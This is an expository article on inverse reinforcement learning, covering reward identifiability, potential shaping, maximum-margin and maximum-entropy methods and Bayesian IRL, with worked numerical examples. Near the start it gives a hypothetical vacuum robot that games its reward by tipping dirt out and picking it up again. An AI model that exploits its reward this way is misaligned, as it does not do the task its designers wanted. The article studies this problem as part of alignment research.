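# Recovering Reward Functions from Demonstrations, and Measuring the Error

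## What does it mean to learn a reward function from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour, and the name also covers methods for solving it. A reward function represents these goals by assigning a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

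Writing down a reward function for a task is often harder than demonstrating the task. If a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for every bit of dirt it picks up, its best plan is to tip the dirt out and pick it up again. The engineer who chose that reward could probably show the robot how to clean a room without much trouble. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that people who know a task can demonstrate it even when they don't know how to program it. The person or program that performs the task is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them.

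### States, actions and Q-values

The standard description of the demonstrator's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (for example, where a robot is and how full its battery is), a set of actions $A$, and a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The MDP also has a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) did so in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that behaviour usually reveals little about the worth of individual actions and that extra freedom in the reward makes overfitting more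 likely.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Follow a policy from some starting state and the rewards come in one after another; their discounted sum, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, is the return. The quantity that does most of the work in IRL is the Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

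$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, assuming the best available action there.

A robot is in a corridor with a charger at the right-hand end. It earns 10 for the step that brings it to the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. On the square next to the charger, stepping right has a Q-value of 10. One square further back, stepping right earns nothing immediately but leads to a square where the best Q-value is 10, so its Q-value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the robot steps left from there and then turns round, it reaches the charger two steps later, so stepping left has a Q-value of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

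The equation can also be rearranged to recover the reward, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value. This takes only a little arithmetic, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this difference.

### The inverse problem

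IRL removes $R$ from this setup and tries to recover it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

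Control engineers studied this problem first. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices (rewards) under which a known control law (policy) is optimal. He gave a complete analysis, though only for linear systems with a single control variable, a fixed linear control law and a quadratic cost. Work in machine learning began with Ng and Russell (2000), who derived three algorithms for MDPs in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them require the demonstrator's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that anyone with real data has. Ng and Russell also ran into a problem the field still has, that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere always does).

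In a typical modern setup, the learner knows the states, the actions and $\gamma$, and receives the demonstrations as a list of state–action pairs, but it never receives the reward. It may or may not know the transition rule. If it has neither the rule nor a simulator, researchers call the setting "strictly batch", and the learner can infer the effects of actions only from the demonstrations. In simulated tests, the experimenters know the true reward because they wrote it, but they withhold it from the learner and use it only to evaluate the result.

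The quantities a learner must estimate depend on how it represents the reward. The simplest representation is a table with one number per state. A grid of 100 squares then has 100 unknowns, and the learner can't directly apply evidence about one square to a similar square elsewhere unless it assumes their rewards are related. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that neighbouring states in simulated adventure games have related rewards.

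A weighted sum of features is more economical:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a).$$

Each reward feature $\phi_i$ is a measured property of the state or action, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much it matters and in which direction. For a car, the features might be speed, distance to the vehicle in front, and whether the car is changing lanes. Three weights then define a reward for every traffic situation the car could meet, including ones absent from the demonstrations. However, the designer has to pick the features. If the driver also cares about the passenger's comfort and no feature measures it, the weights can't represent that preference, and some other weight may absorb its effect. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such omissions as inevitable in real data.

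A neural network removes the need to choose features by hand, since it can compute a reward from a raw description of the state. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes an early method in which researchers trained a network to output a low cost for the demonstrator's trajectories and a higher cost for others (a cost is a reward with the sign flipped). Networks can also represent rewards that no short weighted sum captures. But a network has thousands of parameters or more, none of which means anything by itself, so one can no longer check the learned reward by seeing whether the weight on speed is right.

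### From rewards to choices: the Boltzmann model

Demonstrations only bear on the reward through some assumption about how the demonstrator acts on it. The obvious assumption is perfection: in every state the demonstrator takes an action with the highest Q-value. That is brittle, because a single slip by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward for good. So most Bayesian work follows Ramachandran and Amir and lets the demonstrator err, with a probability that falls as the error gets more expensive. This is the Boltzmann model:

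$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The denominator sums the same expression over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. On the second square of the corridor, the value of stepping right exceeds that of stepping left by $9 - 7.29 = 1.71$. With $\beta = 1$, the robot steps right about 85% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, this falls to 54%, and with $\beta = 5$, the robot steps left about twice in ten thousand steps.

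If the choices in a set of demonstrations are independent given the reward, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Seen as a function of the reward, with the demonstrations held fixed, this product is the likelihood. According to Ramachandran and Amir, independence requires the demonstrator to follow a policy that stays the same over time and to try to collect reward rather than explore. Someone still learning the task breaks both conditions. Bajgar and colleagues list other models of the demonstrator, including one that assigns probabilities to entire trajectories according to their return, one in which the demonstrator is rational apart from occasional lapses, and several that build in specific kinds of irrationality. Each gives a different likelihood, and so may lead to a different reward from the same data.

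The smallest possible case shows what the likelihood can and can't pick up. A demonstrator comes to a fork, turns left or right, collects a reward of $r_L$ or $r_R$, and the trial ends. Nothing follows the choice, so the Q-values are just the two rewards. Set $\beta = 1$. The probability of turning left is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{r_L}}{e^{r_L} + e^{r_R}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_L - r_R,$$

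where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_L}$. The two rewards have dropped out and only their difference $d$ is left. Now suppose that the demonstrator goes left four times out of five. The likelihood is the probability of a left turn, four times over, multiplied by the probability of one right turn:

$$L(d) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right)^{4} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

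| $d$ | Probability of left | Likelihood of 4 lefts and 1 right |
|---|---|---|
| −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.0013 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0313 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.0768 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.0819 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.0717 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0390 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0065 |

The likelihood peaks at $d = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where the predicted share of left turns equals the observed 80%. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 give this difference, but so do 101.39 and 100, or 0 and −1.39. No number of further trials at this fork could tell these pairs apart. In larger problems, adding a constant to all the Q-values at any one state where the demonstrator chooses also leaves the likelihood unchanged, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

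The curve is also rather flat near its top. A difference of 2 explains the five choices almost as well as 1.39 does, and so does a difference of 1, so the data favour left without saying very precisely by how much. What they do say about the size of the difference comes from the one right turn. Had the demonstrator gone left all five times, the likelihood would keep rising as $d$ grew, and no finite value would be best. The scale, moreover, comes from the assumption about $\beta$. Only the product $\beta d$ enters the formula, so an analyst who assumed $\beta = 2$ would put the peak at 0.69. (Turning the curve into a probability distribution over $d$ takes one more ingredient, a prior.)

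### Copying the behaviour and knowing the reward

People recover reward functions for two purposes, which Ramachandran and Amir call apprenticeship learning, where the goal is to act as well as the demonstrator, and reward learning, where the goal is to learn the reward itself. A poker program that models its opponent is an example of reward learning, since the model is meant to estimate how the opponent values money and particular hands, not to copy the opponent's play. Biologists who model animal learning are also interested in the reward itself.

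For the first purpose, one might skip the reward. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a direct map from states to actions. This takes little computation, but the examples come only from states that the demonstrator visited, so a clone that drifts off the demonstrated path has little data on how to act. IRL followed by planning gives the apprentice a reward function that still applies off the path, but it usually takes more computation and needs some model of the environment.

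Even with IRL, good imitation doesn't require learning the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward, but noted that it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R = w^{\top}\phi$, then a policy's expected return is $w^{\top}\mu$, where $\mu$ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. An apprentice whose totals match the demonstrator's therefore earns the same return under every possible $w$, so it doesn't need to know the weights.

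That guarantee holds in the environment where the totals match. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares cloning with IRL using an expert who shows example routes through a city. To extend that example, suppose the expert always takes the riverside road, which is both the fastest and the quietest. One reward penalizes travel time and another penalizes noise. Both reproduce every route in the data, so tests on the original map can't distinguish them. Then roadworks severely slow traffic on the riverside road. A car minimizing travel time now goes through the centre, while one minimizing noise stays by the river, and at most one of them matches what the expert would do.

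This matters because a major reason to use IRL is to handle changed environments. In an example from Osa and colleagues, a four-legged robot learns a cost function for foot placement from demonstrations and uses it to plan its steps on different terrain. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the rewards that explain the demonstrations can have different optimal policies in the new environment, so the learner has to pick one. But earlier results show that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different transition rules. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these results by choosing which environment to request demonstrations in next, so that fewer are needed.

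Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, took up IRL largely through Russell. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He thinks this model is unworkable outside artificial settings because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks and ends up making its users more predictable. He proposes instead that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

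Under the assumptions of the results Russell cites, a machine that is unsure of its objective has no incentive to resist being switched off, because the human reaching for the switch may know something it doesn't. Russell adds that this uncertainty changes the machine's behaviour only while it can still learn about human preferences. If no further evidence can arrive, the machine may as well average over the objectives it considers possible and pursue that average as a fixed objective. In Russell's own framework, the assistance game, the human knows the robot is there and may deliberately teach it, whereas the demonstrator in IRL simply performs the task.

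Bajgar and colleagues see Bayesian IRL as a way to apply these principles, because it starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and narrows it as demonstrations come in. They say the IRL systems used for route-finding in Google Maps and for test vehicles in heavy traffic generally learn a single estimate of the reward instead, without recording which other rewards would have fit equally well.

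## Why can even perfect demonstrations not single out one reward?

If a demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges to that action's probability. With enough demonstrations, a learner can therefore use these counts to estimate the demonstrator's policy, which is the probability of each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this fact to split IRL into two steps, estimating the policy from the data and inferring the reward from the policy. More data makes the policy estimate more accurate, but many rewards fit the policy even when it is known exactly.

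*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any demonstrations because it makes every policy equally good. A reward of 1 for whatever action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other also fits perfectly, but it doesn't explain the demonstrator's behavior. Several plausible rewards can also fit the same demonstrations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or perhaps because it dislikes A.

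### Rescaling and potential shaping

Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The same goes for any positive multiple. (As at the fork, a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices reveal the scale of the reward only to an analyst who knows $\beta$.)

Potential shaping is less obvious. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and add

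$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose a robot moves from a start square to a middle square and then to a goal, where the run ends. At the middle square, it can also turn back. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. We can choose a potential with $\Phi(\text{middle}) = 10$ and 0 elsewhere.

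| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| middle to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| middle to start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

Under the true reward, the trip to the goal returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the shaped reward, it returns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9. The shaped column makes the middle square look desirable and the goal look undesirable, yet the robot makes the same trip under both rewards.

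It also makes the same choice at the middle. With the true reward, going on is worth 1, and turning back once before going to the goal is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the shaped reward, these values are −9 and −9.19. Both have dropped by 10, so the gap is still 0.19. This happens in general because the added terms cancel along a path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does next.

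Taking the bonus back is essential. If the robot simply got a bonus of 9 each time it arrived at the middle, going to the goal would return 9.9, while shuttling between start and middle forever would return 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47. A lecture from Brown University (2024) gives the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known bugs in hand-written rewards to bonuses that lack the potential form. It also shows that, if one assumes nothing about the environment, shaping and positive rescaling are the only safe changes.

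Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping when the task goes on forever, but not when a run can end. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step then gives the robot a reason to finish sooner, and adding 1 gives it a reason to delay finishing. The potential of a terminal state therefore has to be zero.

### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. In a known environment it is larger than shaping and rescaling alone would make it, and its members all have one form. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state and set

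$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)$ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the rest. Moving the discounted sum to the left-hand side gives $Q^*(s,a) = V(s) - \zeta(s,a)$. So $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and acting optimally, and $\zeta$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once instead of the best action. (The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so $\zeta$ is the advantage with its sign flipped.)

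Perfect demonstrations determine neither $V$ nor $\zeta$. In the example, the true reward has $V(\text{start}) = 0.9$, $V(\text{middle}) = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.19$ for turning back. Changing only $V(\text{middle})$ to −9 produces the shaped reward, and setting all three numbers to zero produces the zero reward. The robot would still always go on to the goal if $\zeta$ were 5 or one millionth.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) tightens this slightly. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, then any action it never takes must be suboptimal, so $\zeta$ must be strictly positive there. This condition excludes the zero reward unless the demonstrator uses every action, but it doesn't determine how large $\zeta$ is.

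A demonstrator that makes mistakes gives away more, because the frequency of a mistake indicates its cost. Cao and colleagues work this out for an agent that collects, on top of its reward, a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy at each step. (Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices.) Such an agent follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which $1/\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$ and the Q-values allow for the agent's own randomness later on. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values $v$, exactly one reward fits:

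$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The policy now determines the slack $\zeta$, but $v$ is still arbitrary. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ unknowns, which are the values of $v$ in each state.

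One member of this family needs no planning. When $v = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For a demonstrator who turns left at a fork 80% of the time, this gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The difference is 1.39, the same value that maximised the likelihood earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that behavioural cloning already solves the unrestricted problem, because the logarithms of the cloned policy's probabilities are a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

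### When does the ambiguity matter?

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function of the reward. If two rewards give the same output, even unlimited evidence from that source can't separate them. They also treat the reward's intended use as a function, such as one that takes a reward and returns an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that the evidence can't separate also give the same result in use, which can be proved case by case.

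Letting the reward depend on the next state, as well as on the state and action, adds a further kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action lands the robot on dry ground or on ice with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 2 for dry ground and 0 for ice, so the same plans are best under both.

| Evidence, in unlimited quantity | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
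|---|---|
| Q-values | Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Policy of a Boltzmann demonstrator | The same, plus potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Changes to steps that can't happen |
| Noiseless comparisons of the same stretches | Changes to steps that can't happen, positive rescaling and, in some environments, more |

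The last two rows concern a different kind of data, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Noise helps here because, if the judge makes more mistakes when the two are close, we can infer the size of the difference from the error rate, whereas a perfect judge's choices give only the order. This inference depends heavily on the noise having the assumed Boltzmann form.

Almost all of this ambiguity is harmless for someone who wants an optimal policy in the same environment, because many different rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are the exception. They reveal only which outcome is better, but choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better it is. Under the entropy model, the ambiguity also doesn't affect comparisons between two arbitrary policies, because shaping changes both of their values from a given state by the same amount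 and the difference between them stays the same.

Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can disagree when the environment changes. If the action in the ice example now always lands on ice, one reward pays 1 and the other 0. A third reward, with 102 for dry ground and −100 for ice, would have fitted the old data just as well, but it now pays −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward consistent with the original evidence can take any average value. This result requires a reward that depends on the next state. A reward with one number per state and action can't be shifted between outcomes, but shaping still causes difficulty because the shaping term averages over the old next states, and the stored number doesn't update when those states change.

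All these theorems assume unlimited data from a demonstrator whose behavior matches the model exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, so a real learner may be left with a set of candidate rewards that is wrong as well as too large.

### Evidence and assumptions that narrow the set

One remedy is to observe the same preferences in different circumstances. In the example with shaped rewards of 9, −9 and −10, suppose a second demonstrator has the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.5. It still heads for the goal, because reaching the goal now is worth 1 and reaching it two steps later is worth only 0.25. Under the shaped reward, it would do better to turn back at the middle and keep going back and forth (about −7.3) than to finish (−9). Seeing it walk to the goal therefore rules out the shaped reward, which fit the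 more patient demonstrator perfectly.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If two entropy-regularised agents share a reward but face different discount factors or transition rules, their two policies determine that reward up to an added constant, provided the two problems are "value-distinguishing". The condition concerns functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ on the states for which

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

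holds for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second problem. If at least one of the two functions has to be constant whenever this holds, the problems are value-distinguishing. In the language of shaping, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes what happens when the condition fails: one can shape the reward in each environment, with different potentials, and arrive at the same new reward.

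The equations usually outnumber the unknowns, so two environments are typically enough. But recovering the reward also requires both discount factors, both transition rules, $\lambda$ and accurate policies. If the two environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policies may cause large errors in the reward, even when the condition is satisfied. Letting the learner choose its environments helps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that, for a reward over $d$ states and an accuracy of $\epsilon$, needs a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. However, the algorithm may request demonstrations in any environment, which is a lot to ask of a human demonstrator.

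Several demonstrators in one environment can also help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) declare a level of imperfection for each demonstrator, compute the rewards consistent with it, and keep only those that fit every demonstrator. More data can shrink this set but never enlarge it. However, if a demonstrator is worse than declared, the learner may discard the true reward.

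Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, so that actions matter only for where they lead. Cao and colleagues prove that perfect demonstrations in a single environment then determine the reward up to a constant, under two conditions. First, transitions must be deterministic, or each state must have enough different actions to tell its possible next states apart. Second, all states must be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links joins them.

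A robot on a chessboard that must move to an adjacent square at each step violates the second condition. It alternates between black and white squares, so adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every white square leaves its behaviour unchanged. Letting the robot stand still on just one square removes this ambiguity. The assumption that reward depends only on the state can at least be refuted, since for many policies no such reward exists. It is wrong whenever the actions themselves are undesirable, as hard braking is for a driver.

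Economists usually normalise instead, by fixing part of the reward in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises their practice to the condition

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,R(s,a) = g(s),$$

where the analyst supplies both the weights $\mu$, which add up to one in each state, and the required average $g$. Putting all the weight on one action gives the classic version, in which doing nothing has a known reward, often zero. For each choice of $\mu$ and $g$, exactly one reward fits the behaviour. To find it, the method estimates the policy, takes $\log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$ as a provisional reward, and computes the Q-values of the policy $\mu$ under it. Subtracting their $\mu$-weighted average in each state and adding $g(s)$ back gives the answer.

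How much this normalisation helps identify the true reward depends on where $g$ comes from. At the fork, fixing the reward for right at 0 gives 1.39 for left, whereas making the two rewards sum to zero gives 0.69 for left and −0.69 for right. Each condition gives a unique answer, but we can't tell from behaviour which is true. If $g$ comes from outside evidence, such as recorded outcomes from patients who received standard care, the normalisation adds information. But if the analyst picks zero for convenience, the normalisation is only a convention, and predictions for a changed environment will depend on that choice.

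Shehab and colleagues choose among the possible rewards by favouring simple ones. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that may change at each one, so the ambiguity recurs at every step. Their sparsity method finds the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour and starting a new one when that fails, which provably gives the fewest changes. Their low-rank method looks for the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can reproduce the behaviour, with only the weights changing over time. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they solve an easier convex approximation. Both methods assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator and a reward that really is simple in the chosen sense. If a driver's priorities shifted constantly, the recovered reward would be simpler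 than the true one.

### Rules that pick one reward anyway

When several rewards still fit the demonstrations, a program that has to act must use one of them. Shehab and colleagues report that there is no general agreement on how to choose it.

Maximum-margin methods prefer the reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour look best compared with the alternatives. Ng and Russell's version maximises the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best, summed over states:

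$$\max_R \sum_s \Big[\,Q(s,a^*_s) - \max_{a \neq a^*_s} Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $a^*_s$ is the demonstrated action. Rewards need a size limit, or doubling them would double the margin without end. A linear program can solve this efficiently, and the zero reward loses because its margin is zero. Abbeel and Ng apply the same idea to whole policies, looking for feature weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by as much as possible.

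Preferring a wide margin is a heuristic, and it can select the wrong reward. In the three-square example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the margin is widest when the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each of the other two steps. The gap at the middle grows from 0.19 to 2.09. But the true reward for those other steps was 0, and nothing in the robot's behaviour suggests that they carry a penalty.

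Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many probability distributions over trajectories have those averages. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. When transitions are deterministic, the solution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \exp\Big(\sum_t w^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

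where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weights $w$ that match the averages are also the weights that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under this formula. With random transitions, the same expression has to include their probabilities, and it then favours trajectories that got lucky. Ziebart's later causal version corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

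A driver can take three routes, two of which cross a bridge, and crosses it on 80% of trips. If the only feature is crossing the bridge, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 40% to each bridge route and 20% to the third, with a weight of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the bridge. It adds no preference between the two bridge routes. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe the method as finding a "most non-committal" reward.

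Maximum entropy selects between distributions of behaviour, not between rewards. If the features are rich enough to express a shaping term, different weights produce the same distribution, and the method gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. A short list of features often hides this problem because it can't express the shaped rewards. A neural network can express many of them, so its design and the details of its training determine which one is learned.

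Averaging over the feasible set avoids having to choose a single reward from it. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average performance across a collection of rewards is the optimal policy for their average. The average also stays inside the set. In the example, averaging the true and the shaped reward gives 4.5, −4 and −5, which is the shaping with $\Phi(\text{middle}) = 5$. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* builds on this by planning with the centre of a bounded part of the set.

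Averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations requires a bound on their size, because rewards can be scaled up forever and an unbounded set has no centre. Someone has to choose that bound and how much weight each reward gets within it. Different choices give averages that explain the demonstrations equally well but can lead to different policies in a new environment. Bayesian methods make the weighting explicit as a prior.

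## How does Bayesian inference sample the rewards that fit the demonstrations?

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of picking one. The analyst first chooses a prior, $P(R)$, a probability distribution over reward functions that doesn't depend on the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, which with the Boltzmann model is

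$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)} \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $Q^*_R$ is the Q-values that follow from the reward $R$. The probability of a demonstration also depends on where each action led, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that these transition probabilities are the same for every reward, so they cancel. The denominator $P(D)$ adds up the numerator over all rewards, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

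At the fork, the demonstrator went left four times out of five, and $\beta$ was 1. Suppose the analyst considers only four values for the difference $d$ between the two rewards and gives them equal prior probability.

| $d$ | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.0038 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0313 | 0.0078 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0768 | 0.0192 | 0.42 |
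| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0717 | 0.0179 | 0.39 |

The last column is the posterior, which is the fourth column divided by its total, 0.0459. The posterior mean of $d$ is about 1.18, and the probability that the demonstrator prefers left at all ($d > 0$) is 81%. The maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.39 is a single value, so it doesn't provide this probability.

### Choosing a prior

When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. A uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ assumes nothing beyond the range. If most states probably have a reward near zero, a normal or a Laplace distribution fits better (the Laplace has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails). For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta distribution, which puts most of its probability near the two ends of the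 range. Their Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states instead of treating them as independent. In the adventure games they generated in 2007, they recovered rewards more accurately with this prior than with uniform or normal priors.

With little data, the choice of prior can change the conclusion. If the four values of $d$ have a Laplace-shaped prior, proportional to $e^{-|d|}$, the posterior becomes 0.02, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.14. The most probable difference is then zero, which means the demonstrator doesn't care which way to turn. With the same prior but 20 left turns out of 25, the same share as before, the posterior puts 77% on a difference of 1 and 2% on zero, so the prior has much less influence.

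Demonstrations can narrow the posterior only where the reward affects behaviour. Choices at the fork depend only on $r_L - r_R$. If the prior makes the two rewards independent normal variables with the same variance, the distribution of $r_L + r_R$ stays the same no matter how many trials are observed.

Potential shaping creates the same difficulty in larger problems. The true rewards for the robot on three squares were 0, 1 and 0, and the shaped rewards were 9, −9 and −10. A Boltzmann demonstrator behaves identically under both, so the prior alone determines their relative probability. With independent normal priors of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the true reward is about 3.7 times as probable as the shaped one. With a standard deviation of 1, it is more than $10^{56}$ times as probable. A narrow posterior can therefore come from the analyst's assumption about how large rewards usually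 are rather than from the demonstrations.

### PolicyWalk

The number of candidates multiplies with every state. Four possible values for each of 9 squares give 262,144 reward functions, and for 36 squares there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of reward space in proportion to its probability. Averages over the samples then approximate averages over the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors:

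1. Start at a random grid point $R$ and compute its optimal policy $\pi$.
2. Propose a neighbouring point $\tilde R$, which changes one state's reward by one grid step.
3. Compute the Q-values of $\pi$ under $\tilde R$. If some action now beats the one $\pi$ takes, find the new optimal policy by policy iteration (a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions), starting from $\pi$.
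4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\; P(\tilde R \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay at $R$ and count it again.
5. Return to step 2.

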